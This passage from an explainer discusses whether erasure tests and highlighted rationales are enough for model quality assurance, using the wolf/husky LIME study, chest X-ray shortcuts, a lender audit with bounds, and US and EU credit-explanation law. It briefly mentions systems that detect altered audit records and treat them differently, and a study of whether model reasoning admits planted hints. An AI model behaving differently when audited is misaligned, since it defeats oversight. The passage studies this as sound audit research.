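A famous demonstration of LIME gives the objection some support. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They chose the photographs this way to see whether people would notice. They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier had mislabeled two of the animals, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

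Before they saw any explanations, 12 of the 27 students mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The explanations seem to have helped, but almost half of the students had found the cue from ten examples without them. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the 13 additional students who mentioned snow afterwards might have noticed it anyway.

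Experiments with a fairer comparison are less encouraging. Hase and Bansal showed people the same examples with and without explanations, and LIME helped only on the income records. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large image study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which importance maps helped people no more than the most similar training pictures did.

Developers can also look for shortcuts by testing a network on data from a new hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well networks worked across hospital systems. A large drop in accuracy is a sign of a problem that developers can see without a map, although it doesn't show which cue the network relied on.

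*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check the data instead of the model. Each "detective" is a network that responds to one image property, such as sharpness. If it can separate COVID-19 X-rays from other X-rays, a diagnostic model could use that property as a shortcut. The detectives found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in one public dataset and none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also recommends checking the data before training. But these checks don't show whether a particular model uses a shortcut, and a detective finds only the kind of shortcut it was built to detect.

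The best answer to the objection is that the test examples may have the same fault as the training data. If every wolf in the test set stood in snow and no husky did, a classifier would make no mistakes whether it recognised wolves or only snow. Covering the snow would distinguish the two cases, because it creates an input the test set doesn't contain.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that even data from outside sources can't guarantee that a model relies on signs of disease. For example, if other hospitals also tend to X-ray their sickest patients lying down, a model that recognises the position will still appear to work there.

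A developer who already suspects the snow can test that suspicion with photographs of wolves on grass, or by painting over the snow, which is itself an erasure test. The remaining question is whether rationales help people suspect the right thing in the first place. They did with the newsgroup headers, which look out of place in any list of important words. The evidence is much weaker for people who received gradient maps without a warning, especially when the cues were hard to see.

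### Older results and current language models

None of the success rates above comes from a current language model. Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and LSTMs, and say that models of a different size or design might give different results. Zhou and colleagues' text experiments also used small networks, and Hase and Bansal's students predicted the answers of classifiers that were only 81% to 83% accurate. LIME found 99% of single-word shortcuts in BERT, but it may not do so in a large language model.

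Researchers are still developing tests of highlights for newer models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes two evaluation frameworks, published in 2025 and 2026. The second tests how well highlights show a language model's use of its context. Young's 2026 experiment with planted hints also covered newer models, but it tested whether their written reasoning acknowledged the hint, not whether a rationale would have found it.

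The planted-word test doesn't depend on any particular design, though. A company could fine-tune a copy of its own model to follow an invented word, confirm that the copy does so, and check whether its explanation method ranks that word first. Zhou and colleagues recommend running a test like this before developers explain the model they plan to use.

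## When is knowing what mattered enough for quality assurance?

Someone has to state the requirements before the planned quality assurance checks can begin, because no check can show that a model is good in general. To justify any confidence, a reviewer also has to know how often a check misses the fault it is meant to detect.

Suppose that a lender uses a model to decide on loan applications. Each application contains the applicant's first name, income, debts and payment history, with a short letter about what the loan is for. The lender has four requirements, and erasure helps with some more than others:

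| Requirement | Can erasure confirm it? | Can erasure refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's sex doesn't affect the decision | No, but it can limit how often this happens | Yes, with a single decision |
| Income and debts affect the decision | Yes, for each decision tested | Only if nothing else in the application repeats the information |
| Staff can trace an error to its cause | Only as far as the part of the input responsible | No |
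| The model keeps working in a new region | No | Sometimes, by exposing a shortcut that won't work there |

If changing "Maria" to "Mario" turns a refusal into an approval, the model has broken the rule about sex, and we can tell this without knowing the steps it took. If the decision stays the same, the name made no difference for this applicant, but it might for another, and the letter may contain other clues to the applicant's sex, such as a mention of a husband or maternity leave. Jacovi and Goldberg noticed the same imbalance in a common test of faithfulness, where one counterexample is enough to disprove faithfulness but proving it could require checking every possible input.

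A reviewer might also find that decisions depend on whether the applicant works part-time. The model may use part-time work as a proxy for unstable income or for sex, and erasure can't distinguish the two. But the lender may not need to know which, because it can decide whether part-time work is an acceptable ground for refusal, add that decision to its requirements, and test the model against it directly.

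The law sets some requirements about evidence. According to the European Parliament's summary of the EU's new consumer credit directive, lenders must assess applicants from relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and social networks don't count as an external source. A reviewer can confirm that a decision depends on income by erasing the income and seeing whether the score changes. If it doesn't, the model may be using the same figure from the letter. Even if the score changes, the model might be giving higher incomes worse scores, so the reviewer should also try several incomes. An applicant earning €3,000 a month shouldn't get a worse score than an otherwise identical applicant earning €2,000.

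Tracing an error is harder. Suppose an applicant writes her monthly salary as "2.400", meaning two thousand four hundred, and the model refuses her. When the salary is retyped as "2400", the model approves her. A developer can guess that the system read the number as two euros and forty cents, and can look for the fault in the software that processes the form. But if the network gives too little weight to salaries in general, there is no faulty line of code to find, and the developer can't work out what to change inside the network just from knowing that the salary mattered.

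An organisation that has to trace every step of a decision can build a system that records those steps. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes one called VERDICT, which decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. A language model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logical statements. A solver, a program that checks whether such statements can all be true together, then works out the decision. Doctors can trace the decision back to the record and see what the system assumed about missing information. VERDICT was also more accurate than the systems it was compared with, on 552 pairs of patients and trials from one collection and 363 from another. Its guarantee covers only the steps after the translation, so if the language model misreads the record, the solver can reason correctly and still reach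 a wrong decision.

Erasing inputs from old applications shows how the model behaves on those applications. The lender can also learn of a problem in a new region this way, if the model relies on something that clearly won't carry over, such as the name of a large local employer. Finding no such reliance is weak evidence that the model will work in the new region.

### Disputes, debugging and advice

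Jacovi and Goldberg describe three uses for highlights: disputing a decision, debugging a model and taking its advice. Knowing which cues mattered is most useful when someone disputes a decision and riskiest when someone takes the model's advice.

People who dispute a decision can object that the model ignored something outside the highlight, or that the highlighted text should have led to a different result. Either objection can succeed without knowing the model's steps. The woman with the misread salary only has to show that she earns €2,400. But a short rationale can leave out cues the model used, so the objection that the model ignored something needs its own test. If the highlight contains only "missed payment", the lender can change the applicant's income and run the model again to see whether income mattered too.

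Developers can use highlights to separate errors where the model relied on the wrong part of the input from errors where it relied on the right part but still gave the wrong answer. These need different remedies, so a misleading highlight can waste a lot of work. In the invented film review from earlier, a select-predict model chose its label because of "Iran" but highlighted "disappointed". A developer who trusted the highlight might collect more reviews containing "not disappointed", and the model would still mark down films about Iran.

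People who take a model's advice don't know the right answer. They may trust the model and learn from what it highlights, or they may adjust their trust according to whether it highlights what they expected. An expected highlight can therefore lead them to trust a wrong decision, because it doesn't show what the model concluded from that part of the input. A strange highlight can make them reject a reasonable decision. Unlike someone debugging the model, they often have to act on the highlight without being able to run another test.

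Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, argue that explanation tools are more useful for auditing a system than for making decisions about single patients. A doctor who sees part of a lung highlighted still has to guess whether the model responded to a sign of pneumonia or to something else in the same place. An auditor can compare hundreds of X-rays and may notice that the highlighting repeatedly falls on a hospital's tag. For decisions about patients, Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on rigorous testing, including on data from outside the original hospital.

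Their argument is strongest against using a map to confirm a diagnosis. A map that highlights only the hospital's tag could still give a doctor good reason to seek a second opinion, even though a single map may be wrong.

### How faithful is faithful enough?

Testing has limits too. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) argue in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* that it is often impossible to consider every way a model might fail, so quality assessment should also use explanations. One of their examples is discrimination, where a fairness metric usually needs a list of protected characteristics that will probably be incomplete. Someone reading explanations of the lender's decisions might notice that the model responds to dialect in the letters, even if nobody had thought to test for it.

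Using explanations to find faults works only if people recognise faults they weren't looking for. People did so with the names and headers in the newsgroup posts, but those who saw maps of X-rays without a warning didn't reject the faulty model. Explanations can therefore suggest things to test, but they don't provide a complete list. Once a reviewer suspects that dialect matters, comparing the model's outputs for the same letter in two dialects will give better evidence than more highlights.

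Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also see a role for explanations in audits, so the disagreement with them is smaller than it looks. Madsen and colleagues mention banking as a field where explanations fit existing practice, because regulators already assess models after a bank has built them.

No explanation method will be right for every input, even in an audit. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this is because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. If one counterexample is enough to fail a method, every method will fail. They want researchers to grade faithfulness instead, so that people can say when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful. A method might be good enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some kinds of input but not others. They left defining and measuring these grades to the research community.

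A lender could set such a grade by planting a forbidden cue in a copy of its model and requiring the erasure method to detect, say, at least 70% of the decisions the cue changed. This would grade how well the method finds cues, not how well it describes the model's reasoning. So a high grade is enough for the requirement about sex, but doesn't help with a requirement about steps.

Safety engineers can separate such claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid, Lawton and Habli, 2022) applies this approach to a model that helps doctors decide when to take patients off a ventilator. It concludes that explanations can provide valuable evidence for a safety case but can't establish safety by themselves. For example,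 erasure could support the claim that such a model responds to a patient's oxygen level, but a claim that it works in another hospital would need results from that hospital. If the erasure evidence turns out to be wrong, engineers can see from the written argument which claims relied on it.

### An audit of 300 decisions

Suppose that an auditor picks 300 of the lender's decisions at random and changes every sign of the applicant's sex that she can find in each application. None of the decisions changes. If *p* is the true share of decisions that depend on the applicant's sex, and the test never misses one, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

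(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The auditor can therefore report an upper bound of about 1%. If the true share were higher, a sample with no detections would occur less than 5% of the time.

But erasure does miss things. If it detects only 70% of the decisions that depend on sex, the chance of a detection in any one decision is 0.7*p*. The bound then rises to 0.0099/0.7, or about 1.4%. For a lender that makes 100,000 decisions a year, this would allow for about 1,400 decisions that depend on sex. The detection rate makes a big difference to the bound and to the number of decisions an auditor has to test:

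| Detection rate | Upper bound after 300 decisions with no detections | Decisions needed to lower the bound to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | About 3,000 |
| 70% | 1.4% | About 4,300 |
| 30% | 3.3% | About 10,000 |
| 10% | 9.9% | About 30,000 |

The detection rate is also an estimate. If the auditor found 70 of 100 planted cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 60%. Allowing for both uncertainties raises the bound from 1.4% to about 2.0%. The planted cases may also have been easier to detect than the real ones. A planted cue may appear in one place, while an applicant's letter can reveal their sex in several ways, and erasing only some of them may not change the model's output.

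An average can also hide a serious problem in a small group. If 2% of applicants are recent immigrants, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them. If an auditor finds no use of the forbidden cue in those six decisions, the upper bound on its use in this group is 39%, or 56% with a detection rate of 70%. The overall bound of 1.4% is compatible with a model that uses sex in half of its decisions about recent immigrants. An auditor worried about this group needs to sample it separately.

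The bound also applies only to applications like those in the sample, so it doesn't cover applicants in a new region or a new kind of loan. It doesn't cover an updated model, forbidden cues that the auditor didn't test, or a system that detects altered records and treats them differently, as in the experiments by Slack and colleagues.

If the auditor finds a decision that changes with the applicant's sex, she doesn't need this calculation to conclude that the model fails the requirement. She should still check that the edited application is realistic, because strange input could itself have changed the decision.

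### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Lenders also have to explain individual decisions to applicants. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the principal reasons. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored and may not leave out a principal reason, but it "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant".

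The duty to give reasons and the ban on deliberately treating protected groups differently remain after recent changes to the rules. Shanklin and colleagues report that in 2025 the CFPB withdrew its guidance on notices for decisions by complex algorithms. In 2026, it removed the effects test from Regulation B. Under that test, a policy could be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group.

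The law therefore requires something close to a rationale, a short list of factors that the decision depended on, with no account of the model's steps. The one exception is when an application passes a lender's scoring stage but a person then reviews and refuses it. In that case, the CFPB requires the reasons to come from the review, even if the score used the same factors. Erasing a factor from the application wouldn't show at which stage it led to the refusal, so the lender needs its own records.

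Adverse action notices can leave out useful information. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, which says that consumers should benefit from learning about problems such as "their short residence in the area". The CFPB accepts "length of residence" as a reason, and applicants can easily guess that theirs was too short. But they can't tell from "age of automobile", another acceptable reason, whether the car was too old or too new. A lender could find out by rerunning the model with other car ages. Erasing and replacing inputs can therefore give applicants more information than the law requires.

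Deciding which reasons are the principal ones is harder. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for this. It groups related features into factors and compares the refused applicant with an approved reference applicant. It then uses Shapley averaging to divide the difference in their log-odds of default among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest contributions.

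The result depends on the reference applicant. Nair and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a strong applicant, at a favourable 75th percentile on every predictor, but also allow references closer to the pass mark. Shanklin and colleagues think a reference close to the pass mark fits the notices better, because applicants need to know why they fell short of approval. Suppose a short credit history adds 5 to someone's log-odds compared with a strong applicant, but only 1 compared with someone who barely passed, while late payments add 3 and 2 respectively. The main reason for the refusal is then credit history with the first reference and late payments with the second, although the model and its decision are the same.

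Interactions cause another problem. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments and recent credit inquiries raise the log-odds by fixed amounts:

| Factor | Contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
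| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and credit inquiries. The applicant's log-odds are 9.5 above the reference. Suppose the lender refuses anyone more than 6 above it. Improving late payments alone lowers the figure to 6.5, and improving inquiries alone lowers it to 7, so the applicant would still be refused in either case. Reducing credit use lowers it to 5.5, which is enough for approval. If the lender's record of credit use contains a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

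Ranking factors by the effect of improving each one alone would solve this problem but create another. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, improving only one doesn't help, so both would get a score of zero. Shanklin and colleagues therefore conclude that a lender has to justify its choice by the purpose of the notice, and they don't offer a replacement rule. The lender can calculate both columns without looking inside the model, but it still has to decide what "principal" means.

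### Explaining the procedure in the European Union

EU law requires more than knowing what mattered. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it gave equal weight to certain data about her. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, the opposite of the result the phone company had used.

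In its February 2025 judgment on the case, published by the legal archive BAILII, the EU's Court of Justice says that the customer can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used "and how they have been used". A US notice doesn't have to explain this.

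However, the Court of Justice doesn't require a full account of the computation. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the value it gave each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after the assessment. The Court of Justice said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested the Austrian court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

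This kind of explanation is very close to an erasure test with realistic replacements. For example, the company could change the customer's address, run the assessment again and report the new result. If the Austrian court accepts this explanation, knowing what mattered and how much could be enough for this purpose, even without the steps behind the score.

But the explanation must describe the procedure the company actually applied. If "equal weight" means that each piece of data could move the score by the same amount, changing the data one piece at a time could show that the claim is false, but not how the company produced the score. The court also said that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the actual assessment differed from the one it had sent the customer. Rerunning today's model won't explain the difference if the company used another version or other data at the time, so the company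 also needs reliable records.

A company can't refuse to explain just because the information is a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court might therefore examine more of the procedure than the customer can.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, as Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) reports. Its text, on the legal website LawPlayer, gives applicants a right to a clear explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the "logic and risks involved". Applicants can also give their view and ask for a review of the decision. The directive covers assessments in which a person takes part, while the GDPR right in the Dun & Bradstreet case concerns decisions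 based solely on automated processing. The court's ruling interprets the GDPR, so lenders can't assume that an explanation it allows would also satisfy the directive.

### Checks to run alongside erasure

A lender that relies on erasure should combine it with other checks:

1. **Write down the claim before testing it.** To show that decisions don't depend on sex, the lender has to change every sign of sex in an application. To show that late payments were a principal reason for a refusal, it has to choose a reference applicant and a way to handle interactions.
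2. **Measure the detection rate with planted cues.** Without this number, an auditor can't tell whether 300 decisions with no detections mean a bound of 1% or 10%.
3. **Erase related cues together and try several replacements.** If two reasonable replacements give different results, the lender should report both.
4. **Test the model where it will be used.** Before opening in a new region, the lender should try the model on applications from there and compare its predictions with what happened to similar loans. It should also sample small groups separately.
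5. **Change the stated reasons and run the model again.** *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* proposes this as an automatic test. It changes the facts that a system has named as pivotal and measures how often the decision changes. If an applicant could correct everything in a refusal notice and still fail, the notice is poor guidance, even if each reason in it is accurate.
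6. **Check that the explanations help people do their work.** Madsen and colleagues point out that researchers rarely test explanations of language models in real use, and say that such tests should include explanations from people for comparison. The lender could measure whether staff correct more wrong refusals with rationales than without them, and whether a colleague's explanation helps more.
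7. **Keep records and repeat the tests after every update.** The records should include the model's version, the data it received and the stage at which each application failed.
8. **Use other evidence for requirements about steps.** If the lender has promised that its model calculates affordable repayments before considering the size of the loan, erasing the income or the loan amount can't confirm that order. The lender needs evidence from inside the model, or a system that performs the two calculations separately and records the results.
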